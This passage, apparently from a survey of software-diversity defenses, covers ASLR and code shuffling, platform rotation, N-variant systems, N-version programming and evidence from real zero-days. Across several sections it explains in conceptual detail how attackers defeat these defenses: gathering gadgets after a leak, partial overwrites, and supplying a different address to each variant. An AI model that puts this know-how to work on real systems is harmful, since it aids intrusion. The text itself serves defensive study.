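Changing the layout 100 times as often only quadrupled the slowdown. The protection comes almost entirely from timing, because moving whole functions leaves most gadgets intact. Shuffling the layout of the web server Nginx reduced the number of gadgets without side effects by 24 percent, but the total number of gadgets by only 3 percent.

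### How quickly an attacker can gather gadgets

To find out how often the layout has to change, Ahmed and colleagues measured the speed of just-in-time code reuse. Their tool started from one leaked code address and stopped once it had found every type of gadget on a list. They ran it on 17 applications, including web servers and browsers, with four kinds of list:

| Gadgets on the list | Shortest time | Average time |
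|---|---|---|
| 11 types that together allow any computation | 2.2 seconds | 4.3 seconds |
| The 10 types most common in 15 real gadget chains | 1.5 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| 7 types based mainly on copying data | 3.5 seconds | 5.3 seconds |
| The types used in three real attacks | 2.1 seconds | 4.8 seconds |

They concluded that the longest safe interval is 1.5 to 3.5 seconds, depending on the list. Shuffler can stay below that with a 3 percent slowdown.

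These figures overstate the margin. The tool spent only about 15 percent of its time reading memory and the rest searching what it had read. If an attacker could make the search almost instantaneous, 1.5 seconds would shrink to about 0.2. The tool also ignored gadgets that begin in the middle of an intended instruction, so a more thorough search might finish sooner. The times are also for finding every gadget type, and the last few often took longest, so an attack that can do without the rare types can start much earlier. In the browser NetSurf, the tool found 8 of the 11 types within 0.7 seconds and then nothing new until about 3 seconds had passed.

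However, the tool ran directly on the processor, and an attacker's script in a browser would usually be slower. The attack's speed also depends on how quickly the flaw reveals memory. Snow and colleagues' attack on Internet Explorer 8 took several times longer because the flaw it used revealed memory slowly.

Defenders can also shuffle the code once, but more thoroughly. A tool that moved individual instructions removed about 80 to 90 percent of gadgets, and the remaining gadgets without side effects were no longer enough for arbitrary computation. Its developers had reported a slowdown of about 5 percent, but Ahmed and colleagues measured 23 percent. Reordering functions every 10 milliseconds slowed programs less in measurements.

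### Rotating among whole platforms

A defender can also change the platform (the processor and operating system) a program runs on, because many exploits work only on certain platforms. Okhravi, Riordan and Carter (2014), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Dynamic Platform Techniques as a Defensive Mechanism*, tested this idea with Talent, which pauses a running program, saves its state and resumes it on another platform.

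Okhravi and colleagues used up to five platforms: four versions of Linux (Fedora, Gentoo, Debian and CentOS) and FreeBSD. The program stayed on each for 40 to 60 seconds before moving to another at random. Of two real exploits, one worked on Gentoo and the other on Fedora and CentOS. Each became available at a random time and reached all the platforms in the pool at once. To succeed, the attacker had to control whichever platform was in use for T seconds without interruption. They ran 300 trials of 15 minutes for each pool size.

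Larger pools reduced the attacker's success if the attacker needed more than 120 seconds, but increased it if the attacker needed between 60 and 120 seconds. Okhravi and colleagues found the results so unexpected that they at first suspected mistakes in their data.

Part of the explanation is that no stay lasts longer than 60 seconds, so a longer goal requires several vulnerable platforms in a row. If three of the five are vulnerable, the first platform is vulnerable with probability 3/5. The next is one of the other four, of which two are vulnerable, so the probability for k platforms in a row is

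(3/5) × (2/4)^(k−1)

This is 60 percent for one platform, 30 percent for two and 15 percent for three. Rotation therefore works well against attackers who need control for a long time.

Rotating among platforms can help an attacker who needs only one brief success. The same concern applies to rotating among AI models. Suppose an attacker wants to copy a password file, which takes a few seconds, and already has two exploits that together work on three of a server's five platforms. If the server stays on one platform, chosen at random, it is safe with probability 2/5. If it keeps switching to a different platform at random, the chance that its first three platforms are all safe is 2/5 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 2.5 percent. Even one vulnerable platform would be enough, because the attacker can wait until the server switches to it. For an attacker who steals data continuously, rotation makes no difference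 on average, because the server's expected time on vulnerable platforms is 3/5 of the total either way.

Shorter stays on each platform help if they end before the attack can finish. Suppose each stay lasts 50 seconds, the next platform is safe, and the attacker needs 30 seconds of control. Only attacks that begin in the first 20 seconds can succeed. An attack that needs more than 50 seconds always fails.

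More frequent rotation may also interfere with an attacker's preparations. *Multiple OS rotational environment an implemented Moving Target Defense* (2014) reports that, in tests, attacks on a system that rotated among operating systems succeeded less often when rotations were more frequent. The testers used network scanners and standard attack tools, so they probably had to identify the current operating system before attacking it, whereas Okhravi and colleagues' attacker already had working exploits.

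Some defenses rotate among identical machines instead. One of these, SCIT, restores each machine to a clean state while it is out of use. This removes intruders, but they can get back in with the same exploit.

### Attackers who learn from past changes

Frequent changes lose much of their value if the attacker can predict them. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) studies this problem in simulated power grids. Grid operators estimate the state of the network from sensor readings and check whether the readings are consistent with each other. An attacker who knows the electrical properties of the lines can forge readings that pass this check. The operator can defend against this by slightly changing the reactance of some lines, which affects how power flows through the network. Forged readings based on the old values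 then no longer fit.

Most methods calculate a single best set of changes for each situation, so the grid returns to similar settings whenever demand is similar. Xiao and Weng trained a model to generate five alternatives for each situation, so the operator can choose one at random. They then simulated an attacker who recorded readings under each defense and trained a neural network on them to forge better ones.

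Operators detected fewer forgeries as the attacker collected more readings. Detection fell fastest with the single best plan and stayed much higher with a random choice among five alternatives. Always using the highest-rated of the five gave results in between. Both methods chose from the same sets of alternatives, so the difference between them is good evidence that unpredictability helps. Random choice protected the grid better over time even though it often meant using a plan that was worse on its own.

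These are simulations of Xiao and Weng's own method, and the test of learning attackers used only one model grid, with 118 nodes. They don't show how well random choice would work against an attacker who learns to recognize all the recurring settings.

### Coverage, unpredictability and timeliness

*On the Challenges of Effective Movement* (Hobson, Okhravi and colleagues, 2014) proposes three tests for a moving-target defense. It divides everything an attacker could use into a static part, S, and a moving part, D. The tests use entropy, H, and mutual information, I(X; Y), which is the number of bits Y reveals about X.

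- Coverage: I(D; S) = 0, and S alone is not enough for an attack.
- Unpredictability: H(D) is much greater than 0.
- Timeliness: I(D at time t0 + T; D at time τ) = 0 for every τ up to t0, where T is the time an attack takes once the attacker has all the necessary information.

Hobson and colleagues treat coverage as all or nothing. ASLR fails this test if it leaves the main program in place and that program contains enough gadgets for an attack. Changing the layout more often does not help, because the attacker doesn't need the parts that move.

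The amount of unpredictability a defense needs depends on the attack. A choice among five platforms provides at most log2(5), or about 2.3, bits of entropy. If the same platform never comes up twice in a row, an attacker who knows the current one has only four candidates for the next. That leaves 2 bits, so knowing the current platform gives the attacker about 0.3 bits of information about the next one.

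Timeliness requires the layout to change after the attacker's last observation and before the attack takes effect. Ordinary ASLR fails this requirement as soon as an address leaks, because the layout stays the same until the next restart. The new layout must also differ from all earlier ones, so a power grid that returns to old settings fails the requirement however often the settings change.

The limit of 1.5 to 3.5 seconds that Ahmed and colleagues measured assumes that the attacker must first gather many gadgets. If a single leaked function address is enough, the layout has to change more often. When the attack follows 40 milliseconds after the leak, a layout that changes once a second will change in time in only about 4 percent of cases. A layout that changes every 10 milliseconds will always change in time, at the 12 percent slowdown measured for Shuffler.

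## Running different variants side by side

An N-variant system feeds the same input to several differing copies of a program, called variants, and raises an alarm when they behave differently. Unlike a randomized program, it doesn't need a secret that an attacker could guess or learn from an information leak. The attacker instead needs one input that takes over all the variants at once, and for some kinds of attack a designer can make sure that no such input exists.

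In 1968, Knowlton proposed running two differing copies of a program together to find programming errors. Cox, Evans and colleagues developed the method into a defense against attackers in *N-Variant Systems* (2006).

### Two variants with no address in common

In their design, a replicator sends each input to every variant, and a monitor compares what the variants do.

Suppose the first variant uses only memory addresses below 50000, and the second keeps everything 50,000 higher. The library function from the running example, which starts other programs, is at 8400 in the first variant and at 58400 in the second. An attacker overflows the buffer and writes 8400 over the return address, and both variants receive this input. The first jumps to the function, but the second has no memory at 8400, so the operating system stops it with an error. If the attacker writes 58400 instead, the attack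 takes over the second variant and crashes the first. The prototype separated the addresses by their first bit, which was 0 in one variant and 1 in the other.

The monitor has to act before the hijacked variant can do damage. A program normally changes files or sends data through system calls, which are requests to the operating system. Cox and colleagues modified the Linux kernel so that a variant that makes a system call must wait until the other variant makes one. If the two calls match, the kernel carries out the call once and gives both variants the result. If they differ, or if one variant has crashed, the kernel blocks the call. The attacker's instructions may run briefly in one variant, but they cannot write a file or send a reply.

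The design depends on two conditions. Let S_t be the state of the original program after t steps and S_t,v the state of variant v. The function C_v converts the variant's state back into the original form. In the example, it subtracts 50,000 from every address in the second variant.

- Normal equivalence: without an attack, C_v(S_t,v) = S_t for every variant v.
- Detection: if an input compromises one variant, it puts at least one other variant into a state that the monitor recognizes as an alarm, such as a crash.

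Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues, in *Security through Redundant Data Diversity* (2008), express the second condition as a formula for two variants. If R0 and R1 are the functions that encode a value for each variant, the reverse functions must never agree:

R0⁻¹(x) ≠ R1⁻¹(x) for every x

The first variant reads 8400 as 8400, while the second reads it as 8400 − 50,000, which is not a valid address. A number that an attacker injects means something different in each variant because it has not gone through R0 or R1, the step that lets the program's own addresses mean the same thing in both.

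The attacker may know both layouts in full, and Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues write that designers can publish the keys. If only one copy ran, choosing between two layouts would provide one bit of entropy and an attacker would guess right half the time, but when both layouts run together, no single guess is right for both. Leaking an address often fails too, because the two variants try to send different numbers. In *Divide and Conquer*, Vinck, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) attacked the web server Nginx under ReMon, an existing N-variant system. ReMon stopped the attack as soon as it tried to leak a code address.

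### Varying instructions and user numbers

Cox and colleagues also built two variants to defend against code injection, placing the tag 10101010 before every instruction in one and 01010101 in the other. Software checks and removes the tag just before the instruction runs. Injected instructions reach both variants with the same tags, so at least one variant rejects them. Instruction-set randomization stops the same attacks, but only while its key stays secret.

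Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues varied the numbers that identify users. On Unix systems, user 0 is the administrator, and an attacker who can overwrite a stored user number with 0 gains the administrator's rights. Their second variant flips every bit of each user number except the first, because the Linux kernel gives negative user numbers a special meaning. The administrator is therefore number 2,147,483,647 in that variant. If an attacker writes 0 into both variants, it identifies the administrator in the first but some other user in the second, and the monitor detects the difference at the next system call that uses the number. This variation also works against attacks that don't need an address.

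### Attacks that affect all variants alike

Separate address ranges do not stop attacks that rely on relative distances. The 17-byte user name from the earlier example still overwrites the administrator byte, because that byte directly follows the name in both variants. Both variants grant the extra rights, so the monitor detects no difference.

Encoding the data differently in each variant does not always help. *Automated Software Diversity*, an article by Galois, a company that built such systems, considers a program that treats any value other than 0 as "administrator". The attacker's value decodes to a different meaningless value in each variant, but almost none of these are 0, so the variants almost always all treat the attacker as an administrator. Galois solves this by having the monitor compare the values themselves before the program acts on them.

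A partial overwrite also succeeds if it leaves the first byte of an address unchanged, because that byte holds the only bit that differs between the variants. Another research group therefore added an extra offset to the second variant so that the later bytes differ too. This makes such an attack likely, but not certain, to fail.

A deputy attack can make each variant translate the attacker's input into an address that is valid for that variant. For example, if the attacker changes a number that the program later adds to one of its own addresses, each variant reaches the corresponding place in its own memory. Circumvention attacks such as SQL injection also work, because all the variants pass the same harmful command to the database.

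According to Cox and colleagues, an attacker can also try to break normal equivalence first, by using some small difference between the variants to bring them into different states. The first variant might then pass the next message to flawed code while the second handles it harmlessly, so the message can compromise the first without crashing the second. The monitor would catch this if it compared the variants' complete states after every instruction, but that would be far too slow, so the prototype compares only system calls.

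### What a second variant costs

Cox and colleagues first ran the variants on separate computers, which raised the average response time of a web server from 0.2 to 2.9 milliseconds. They then moved the variants and the monitor onto one computer and measured Apache with a standard web-server test, using one client computer for a light load and six for a heavy load.

| Configuration | Light load: throughput | Light load: response time | Heavy load: throughput | Heavy load: response time |
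|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Apache | 2.36 MB/s | 2.35 ms | 9.70 MB/s | 17.65 ms |
| Two variants, separate addresses | 2.04 MB/s | 2.77 ms | 5.06 MB/s | 34.20 ms |
| Two variants, tagged instructions | 1.80 MB/s | 3.02 ms | 3.55 MB/s | 48.30 ms |

Running two variants with separate addresses made responses take about 18 percent longer under light load. Under heavy load, throughput fell by 48 percent and the response time nearly doubled. The system performs every calculation twice but reads each file and sends each reply only once. A lightly loaded server spends much of its time waiting for disks and the network and can do the second calculation then, but a busy server has no idle time to use. The test computer had a single Pentium 4 processor, and Cox and colleagues expected machines with several processors to do better if some would otherwise be idle.

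Later systems reduced the time variants spend waiting for each other. After a low-risk system call, one variant, the leader, carries on without waiting, and the others check their own call against the leader's record when they reach the same point. For dangerous calls, such as starting another program, all the variants still wait. Vinck and colleagues consider the loss of security minor because the other variants are usually only slightly behind the leader.

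Moving the monitor out of the kernel keeps a flaw in the monitor from endangering the whole computer, but it can make system calls much slower. Vinck and colleagues measured a trivial system call at 0.09 microseconds normally and 17.03 microseconds with the monitor in a separate process. ReMon reduced the time to 0.64 microseconds by handling low-risk calls with a second monitor inside the variant's own process.

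### Differences without an attack

Variants can also behave differently when nobody is attacking them, and the monitor cannot distinguish these differences from an attack. The first prototype by Cox and colleagues raised false alarms because a page that included the time could differ between the two computers. The kernel version fixed this by reading the clock once and giving both variants the same time.

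A program can also read some changing values without a system call. Processors have a time counter and often a random number generator, and each variant that reads them gets a different value. Designers have to find and intercept these reads or change the program.

Threads are harder to control. If two threads of a server each write a line to a log, the order of the lines may differ between variants. The monitor then detects different system calls and raises an alarm. Attackers might also exploit the timing to bring the variants into different states. The Apache version that Cox and colleagues tested avoided the problem by handling requests in separate processes. Signals, messages that the operating system can send to a program at any moment, cause similar trouble when they reach the variants at different points in their execution.

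Diversity can cause false alarms. A program that processes items in order of their memory addresses may process them in a different order in each variant. Vinck and colleagues write that even the best current systems cannot reliably prevent false alarms caused by differences in memory layout.

### When an alarm stops the service

Cox and colleagues consider an attack defeated if the worst it can do is stop the service. An attacker who only wants to interrupt the service can therefore resend the same harmful input after every restart.

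*n-m-Variant Systems* (Polinsky, Martin and colleagues, 2019) keeps a web service running by using a pool of m identical servers for each of n variants. The system sends each request to one randomly chosen server from each pool. If those servers then send different commands to the database, the system blocks the commands and restores only those servers from a clean copy, while the others keep working.

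Their design must handle an attacker who takes over servers one at a time, using a different exploit for each variant. A hijacked server goes unnoticed if it sends no unusual commands to the database. The attacker then waits for a request that happens to reach a hijacked server in every pool. Those servers can all send the same harmful command. With n pools of m servers each, there are m^n possible combinations of servers. If one server is hijacked in each of two pools of 25, the probability that a request reaches both is 1/25², or 1 in 625. With four pools of 15, the probability of reaching all four hijacked servers is 1/15⁴, or 1 in 50,625.

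The system also restores servers regularly, without waiting to detect an attack, to remove such intruders. Polinsky and colleagues estimated that two pools of 25 would resist a skilled attacker for 108 seconds and four pools of 15 for 12 days. Both figures assume that a tenth of all requests are malicious and that the system restores half of the servers used for each request. Throughput fell by 65 percent with two pools, a large loss for less than two minutes of protection, and by 83 percent with four.

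*Inuring* (Schulte, Yong and Melski, 2019) instead repairs the flaw that an attack reveals. After the first alarm, the system finds the instructions that tried to use forbidden memory and replaces them with a prepared version that makes the variants vote before each access. Every variant checks whether the address is allowed. If even one check fails, all the variants skip the write, or read a zero instead of the stored value. Voting on every access from the start would be too slow, because the variants would constantly have to wait for each other.

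Schulte and colleagues tested this on a copy of Apache with deliberately added flaws. The first attack on a flaw made the server restart, but later attacks on the same flaw did not. The server also kept running after skipping the harmful operation, although a different program might need the value that the skipped operation would have written.

The repair works only if at least one variant detects the attack, even when the attack uses only relative distances. Schulte and colleagues therefore arranged the program's data so that no distance leads from one object to another in every variant. For two objects, reversing the order in the second variant is enough. But with three objects, ordered A B C in one variant and C B A in the other, one step to the right of B leads to C in the first and to A in the second, so neither crashes. Adding gaps between objects solves this. For example, four objects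 fit into six places with the order A B _ _ C D in the first variant and D C _ _ B A in the second. In their scheme, sixteen objects need 54 places with two variants but only 19 with four. The method does not yet cover the stack or the heap, and it does not separate fields within one record, such as the user name and the administrator byte.

### Two sound techniques that combine badly

In *Composition Challenges for Automated Software Diversity*, Davis, Larsen and colleagues (2016) found combinations of diversity techniques that an attack can defeat even though it could not defeat either technique alone. This is contrary to what a simple calculation might suggest, which is that if a random change leaves one variant vulnerable with probability P, then N variants are vulnerable together with probability P^N, and further random changes reduce this probability. The Galois article explains one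 of these combinations, restated here with the addresses from the running example.

The function the attacker wants is at address 8400 in the first variant and 58400 in the second. In both variants, the return address comes directly after the 16-byte buffer, so bytes 17 to 20 of the input overwrite it. Those bytes can hold only one of the two addresses, so the attack fails.

Suppose the designer also shuffles the variables on the stack. In the first variant, a four-byte variable now sits between the buffer and the return address, so bytes 21 to 24 of the input overwrite the return address. In the second, that variable sits before the buffer, so bytes 17 to 20 still overwrite it. The attacker sends 16 bytes of filler, then 58400, then 8400. Each variant's return address is overwritten with the correct address for that variant, and both jump to the function. Shuffling would make a single copy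 harder to attack, but here it lets the attacker supply a different address to each variant.

Galois recommends including two variants whose data has the same relative layout but whose code addresses and data encodings differ. An attacker then cannot send them different values. A third variant with the data in reverse order can catch overflows that run in only one direction.

Cox and colleagues had already given the more general rule that, for each kind of attack, the system needs two variants that differ only in the property meant to stop it. Combining n such properties takes n + 1 variants. To vary both addresses and instruction tags, for example, a designer can run the original, a variant with only the addresses changed, and a variant with only the tags changed. Every additional property requires another full copy of the computation, unless the designer can show that two properties do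 not interfere with each other.

### What DARPA's program built

Through its Cyber Fault-tolerant Attack Recovery (CFAR) program, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded several teams to make N-variant systems practical. According to DARPA's *Cyber Fault-tolerant Attack Recovery*, the program aimed to protect existing and planned military and civilian software without changing how people use it. The agency saw an opportunity in the spread of multicore processors, which can run several variants at once.

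Galois won a $10 million contract with the security company Trail of Bits, Immunant, and the University of California, Irvine (Washington Technology, *Galois wins $10M contract to develop defensive software systems*, 2016). Trail of Bits worked on creating variants of programs whose source code is unavailable (Trail of Bits, *Protecting Software Against Exploitation with DARPA’s CFAR*, 2018).

A team led by the University of Virginia and Apogee Research also worked without source code. Co, Davidson and colleagues described the system in *Double Helix and RAVEN* (2016). Double Helix analyzes a program file and generates the variants, and RAVEN runs and compares them. Eight months into the project, the system could handle single-threaded programs, and the team was preparing to protect Apache. Another organization supplied test programs with known flaws and inputs that exploited them. The system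 detected attacks of the kinds its variations covered, though Co and colleagues gave no detection rates. The team also wanted to prove mathematically that variants behave like the original, but had managed this only for simple programs.

In one test, the variants diverged on a harmless input. Co and colleagues first suspected that their tool had damaged the program, but then found a previously unknown bug in the program itself that made it read and write past the end of a buffer. The original program had shown no sign of the bug on the same input.

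Another alarm did come from one of their own tools, which rewrites a variant while it runs. The tool makes different system calls in each variant, and the monitor reported this as a divergence. They exempted the tool's system calls from comparison, so the system's security now also depends on the tool having no exploitable flaw. RAVEN later ran the variants in Schulte and colleagues' repair experiment.

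### Running variants for only part of a program

In 2025, Vinck and colleagues wrote that N-variant systems had seen "little to no adoption in the real world". They blamed this on many of the systems needing source code, and on the extra processor time and memory that each variant uses. Their system, FortDivide, runs two variants only while the program is in its riskiest parts, such as the code that interprets requests from visitors. The rest of the time, one variant, the leader, runs alone while the other is suspended.

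While the second variant is suspended, the leader keeps changing its own memory. Before the second variant resumes, FortDivide has to copy those changes over and translate any addresses they contain. The two variants can share memory pages until one of them writes to a page, which avoids much of the copying. Finding the addresses is harder. When FortDivide searched the heap for them automatically at each switch, Nginx's throughput fell to 2.3 percent of normal. When the locations were prepared in advance, partly by hand, throughput stayed between 97 and 99.5 percent. The server lighttpd reached 71 percent.

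These results are for protecting a narrow part of the code in Nginx, which accounted for about 7.5 percent of the processor work. The total work therefore rose to roughly 107.5 percent of normal, compared with 200 percent for running two complete variants. When the protected part was wider and included sending the reply, the total was about 182 percent, which saves little.

The narrow choice also weakened the protection. Nginx sent its replies while the leader was running alone, so the monitor had nothing to compare them with and missed a leak of code addresses that ReMon had caught. Vinck and colleagues then tried to take over the program, but failed because the second variant crashed. A complete attack did succeed in a separate demonstration. The attacker leaked an address while the leader was running alone, then used a flaw in the protected part to overwrite a pointer that the program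 followed only after the second variant had stopped. ReMon blocked the same attack, but FortDivide could block it only after the researchers moved the boundary so that both variants were still running when the program sent its output.

FortDivide's automatic search for addresses was dangerous as well as slow. In an attack on Nginx, it found the addresses in the attacker's gadget chain and translated them for the second variant, so the attack succeeded. Vinck and colleagues advise using the search only during development.

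### Programs written by separate teams

N-version programming, a method from the 1970s, also runs several programs side by side. Separate teams write the same program from the same specification, and the system accepts the majority answer. The method was meant to keep software reliable despite programming errors. It can also catch errors in a program's logic, which engineered variants all share because they come from the same source.

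The method works well if the versions fail independently. Suppose each of three versions gives a wrong answer on one input in 1,000. If their failures are independent, each pair fails together on one input in a million, and the majority is wrong on about three in a million. But if the second version fails on half of the inputs where the first fails, those two fail together on one input in 2,000.

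In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether versions of a program that are written independently also fail independently. Programmers working separately wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and each version went through a million tests. Many versions failed on the same inputs, according to Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded systems. The failures coincided more often than chance would explain, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

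Knight and Leveson limited this conclusion to the problem that their programmers had solved. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed it. The experiment shows that a designer cannot simply multiply the versions' failure rates, but separate versions can still be useful because a majority vote can correct errors that only one version makes. Testing a new system cannot easily settle whether its versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify that assumption at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

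Shared errors matter even more for security, because an attacker can search for even rare inputs on which all versions fail. Knight later worked with Cox and colleagues on N-variant systems, whose variants share every programming error but differ by construction in the one property that a particular kind of attack needs. This design supports a guarantee against that kind of attack but offers no protection against others. Cox and colleagues suggested combining engineered variants with independently developed software by running two variants of Apache next to Microsoft's web server. The third server might reveal attacks on Apache's logic, but different servers also answer ordinary requests slightly differently, which makes false alarms more likely.

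Writing N versions costs about N times as much as writing one, which largely confined the method to safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with the method again because language models can write many versions cheaply. The versions' failures are still not necessarily independent, and versions written by the same model may share its mistakes.

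## Measuring what randomization costs real attackers

The attack times in the earlier sections come from researchers who chose the target and sometimes planted the flaw. Such tests show that a defense can fail, but not how much money and work it adds to a real attack or how many attackers it deters. Attackers rarely publish their expenses, so analysts estimate them from the exploits they catch, the systems those exploits target and the prices buyers pay.

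### Information leaks in real attacks

ASLR should often force an attacker to find two flaws, one that reveals an address and one that lets the attacker take over the program. One possible measure of this extra work is therefore how often real attacks include a separate information leak.

Since 2014, Google's Project Zero security research team has tracked zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has repaired them. Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, counted 58 for 2021. Of these, 39 (67 percent) were memory corruption flaws, the kind that ASLR should make harder to exploit. Chromium accounted for 14 of the 58, and only one of those was an information leak.

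The count of one leak in 14 can understate the work ASLR adds for attackers, because a single flaw can often both reveal memory and give the attacker control. In Snow and colleagues' attack on Internet Explorer 8, one overflow let the script do both. Google Project Zero (2021) found the same advantage in a set of real Chrome exploits. They all used errors in the compiler that translates a page's scripts, and such errors usually let an attacker get past ASLR without a second flaw. Getting past it still takes extra work, which analysts could estimate from the exploits themselves, but only 5 of the 58 zero-days from 2021 had a publicly available sample.

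Attackers also don't need a leak if the randomization is incomplete. Google Project Zero's *Defeating KASLR by Doing Nothing at All* (2025) describes such a gap in KASLR, the kernel's version of ASLR. Pixel phones load the kernel at the same place in physical memory at every boot, and the kernel maps all physical memory at a fixed virtual address. An attacker can therefore calculate where the kernel's contents appear in that mapping.

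The records also cover only the attacks that someone noticed. Stone (2020) tried to draw technical lessons from the 20 zero-days detected in 2019, but concluded that detection was too poor to support them. One Google analyst and one security company had found more than half of the 20, and before that year the record contained no Android zero-days. When the total rose from 25 in 2020 to 58 in 2021, Stone attributed the increase mainly to better detection and disclosure. The yearly totals therefore cannot show whether attacks are becoming harder.

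### Which systems attackers choose

Microsoft's products accounted for 11 of the 20 zero-days in 2019, enough for Stone to compare old and new versions of Windows. Only 4 of the 11 exploits worked on the latest release, and 3 of those 4 targeted Internet Explorer, which Microsoft kept only for compatibility. Six of the 11 targeted Win32k, a part of the Windows kernel, but analysts saw none of these work against the latest Windows 10. Win32k's share of Windows zero-days fell from 75 percent in 2019 to 20 percent in 2021.

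These figures suggest that newer versions of Windows are harder to attack, but ASLR alone cannot explain the difference, because Windows 7 had it too. Stone points instead to Microsoft's work to reduce the ways an attacker can reach Win32k, and adds that analysts may be better at detecting attacks on old software.

The share of known vulnerabilities that attackers exploit would be even harder to interpret, because it falls whenever a company finds and repairs more flaws that nobody was attacking, even if exploits are as easy to write as before.

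### What exploit prices include

Exploit prices seem to measure cost more directly. Citing Zerodium, a company that traded in exploits, Stone claims that phone exploits sold for at least twice as much as comparable desktop ones. According to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, a 2025 account of a new defense, commercial spyware makers target a very small number of people with exploit chains that cost millions of dollars.

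An exploit chain for a phone may combine several flaws to enter an app, learn addresses, escape the app's sandbox (the restrictions that isolate it from the rest of the phone) and take over the kernel. The chain's price covers all of these steps and also depends on buyers' demand for access to phones. To isolate how much address space layout randomization (ASLR) adds to the price, a buyer would have to compare exploit prices for two products that differ only in ASLR.

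Exploit prices also depend on reliability. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, note that an attacker may get only one attempt, so buyers need exploits that work consistently. Even a few random bits matter to these buyers. An exploit that succeeds once in 4,096 attempts is useful against a local program that the attacker can restart 300 times per second, but almost worthless against a journalist's phone, where a failed attempt may expose the flaw.

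### One attack for many machines

Forrest and colleagues expected diversity to help most against mass attacks, and Molnar expected the same of ASLR. A worm would have to guess the layout or find a leak on every machine. At the rates calculated earlier, guessing takes a few minutes per machine with 16 random bits and about ten days with 28.

Android phones offer some indirect field evidence because their software varies, though not as a deliberate defense. Stone explains that manufacturers use and modify many kernel versions, so an attacker generally has to maintain many exploits to cover a large share of phones. Five of the seven Android zero-days in 2021 avoided needing so many exploits by targeting the software that controls the graphics processor. Most phones use one of two graphics processors, so two exploits can cover most phones. The variety did constrain attackers, who responded by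 attacking a part that many phones share.

Other mass attacks don't depend on memory layout. In 2021, attackers combined four zero-days against Microsoft Exchange, a mail server. Stone describes the flaws as letting them send forged requests, write files and make the server process unsafe data. Randomizing addresses does little against such flaws, because the same attack can work on one unpatched server after another.

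Apple states that no widespread malware attack on the iPhone has ever succeeded. This fits the prediction about mass attacks, but iPhones also restrict which apps can run, isolate apps from each other and receive regular updates.

### Defenses that arrived together

A fall in successful attacks after ASLR was introduced could be due to ASLR or to other changes, because ASLR came into general use in the same years as non-executable memory, browser sandboxes and automatic updates. Windows, for instance, received non-executable memory in 2004 and ASLR in 2007.

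The effects of ASLR and non-executable memory depend on each other. Heap spraying makes ASLR far less useful if memory is executable. Non-executable memory is in turn far less useful without ASLR, because attackers then know where every gadget is. Analysts therefore cannot assign ASLR a single value independent of the other defenses.

The quality of patches also affects how much work an attack takes. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, found that a quarter of the zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to publicly disclosed flaws. In one case, the same attackers exploited four variants of an Internet Explorer flaw, partly because Microsoft's patches were incomplete. Attackers who can adapt an old exploit avoid work that address randomization would not have imposed.

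### Why most diversity schemes were not deployed

Every major operating system includes ASLR, but few of the finer-grained schemes in the earlier sections have been used outside research. A typical example is a version of KASLR that shuffles individual functions. Developers proposed it for Linux in February 2020, but the standard kernel still did not include it in January 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects.

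Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026), in *Rising From the Ashes*, a June paper on using AI agents for defense, give four reasons why moving-target defense and software diversity did not spread:

- The system has to change faster than the attacker can adapt, often within seconds, and human administrators cannot reconfigure it that quickly.
- The work requires experts in compilers, network architecture or runtime systems (the software that supports a program while it runs), and there are few of them.
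- Every system has its own performance limits and dependencies, so a scheme designed for one rarely suits another.
- Designers have to balance security against speed, compatibility and the ability to verify the result, and no known algorithm tells them what to vary or how often.

The first reason applies better to networks than to programs, since Shuffler can reorder a program's functions every 10 milliseconds without human help. The third and fourth fit the history of program diversity. Linux had to limit its first version of ASLR because of Oracle's memory use, and unique copies of a program complicate crash reports, updates and digital signatures. Slowdowns and the need for source code also discouraged adoption.

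Ciocarlie and colleagues argue that AI agents could remove these obstacles by studying a system, generating variants and deciding when to switch between them, but they report no test of this. An agent might save much of the expert labor, but someone would still have to check that every variant works, and the variants would still use extra processor time and memory.

### Defenses that rely less on a hidden layout

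Defenders have increasingly turned to methods that prevent or detect the memory error itself. The most thorough is to use a memory-safe language, which does not normally let a program write past the end of a buffer. Apple uses Swift, its own memory-safe language, for new code and to rewrite selected older parts. But Ciocarlie and colleagues note that much old code remains in C and C++ because rewriting it costs more than its owners expect to gain.

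Control-flow integrity leaves the memory error in place but restricts where a program can jump. In 2018, Apple began building a related protection into its processors. It signs pointers cryptographically, so an attacker who overwrites one needs a valid signature. The location of the code then matters less, but the scheme fails if the attacker can learn or forge signatures. Apple acknowledges that timing differences in the first version of this protection could have revealed a valid signature.

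With memory tagging, when a program requests a piece of memory, the system gives that piece a small number, called a tag, and puts the same tag in the pointer to it. At each access, the processor compares the two tags and stops the program if they differ. The processor designer Arm published its version in 2019.

Suppose a 16-byte buffer has tag 3 and the next piece of memory has tag 7. If the program writes a 17th byte through its pointer to the buffer, the write fails because the pointer's tag is 3 and the memory's is 7. The system always gives neighboring pieces different tags, so catching this overflow does not depend on chance. It also changes the tag when it reuses a piece of memory, so an old pointer's tag no longer matches.

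Tags are only a few bits long, so attackers can again try to guess them. A four-bit tag, for example, has 16 possible values, so an attacker who aims an old or forged pointer at a distant piece of memory has a 1 in 16 chance of matching its tag. A wrong guess crashes the program and leaves a record. If the program restarts with new tags each time, the attacker still needs only 16 attempts on average, so tagging works best where someone responds to the first few crashes.

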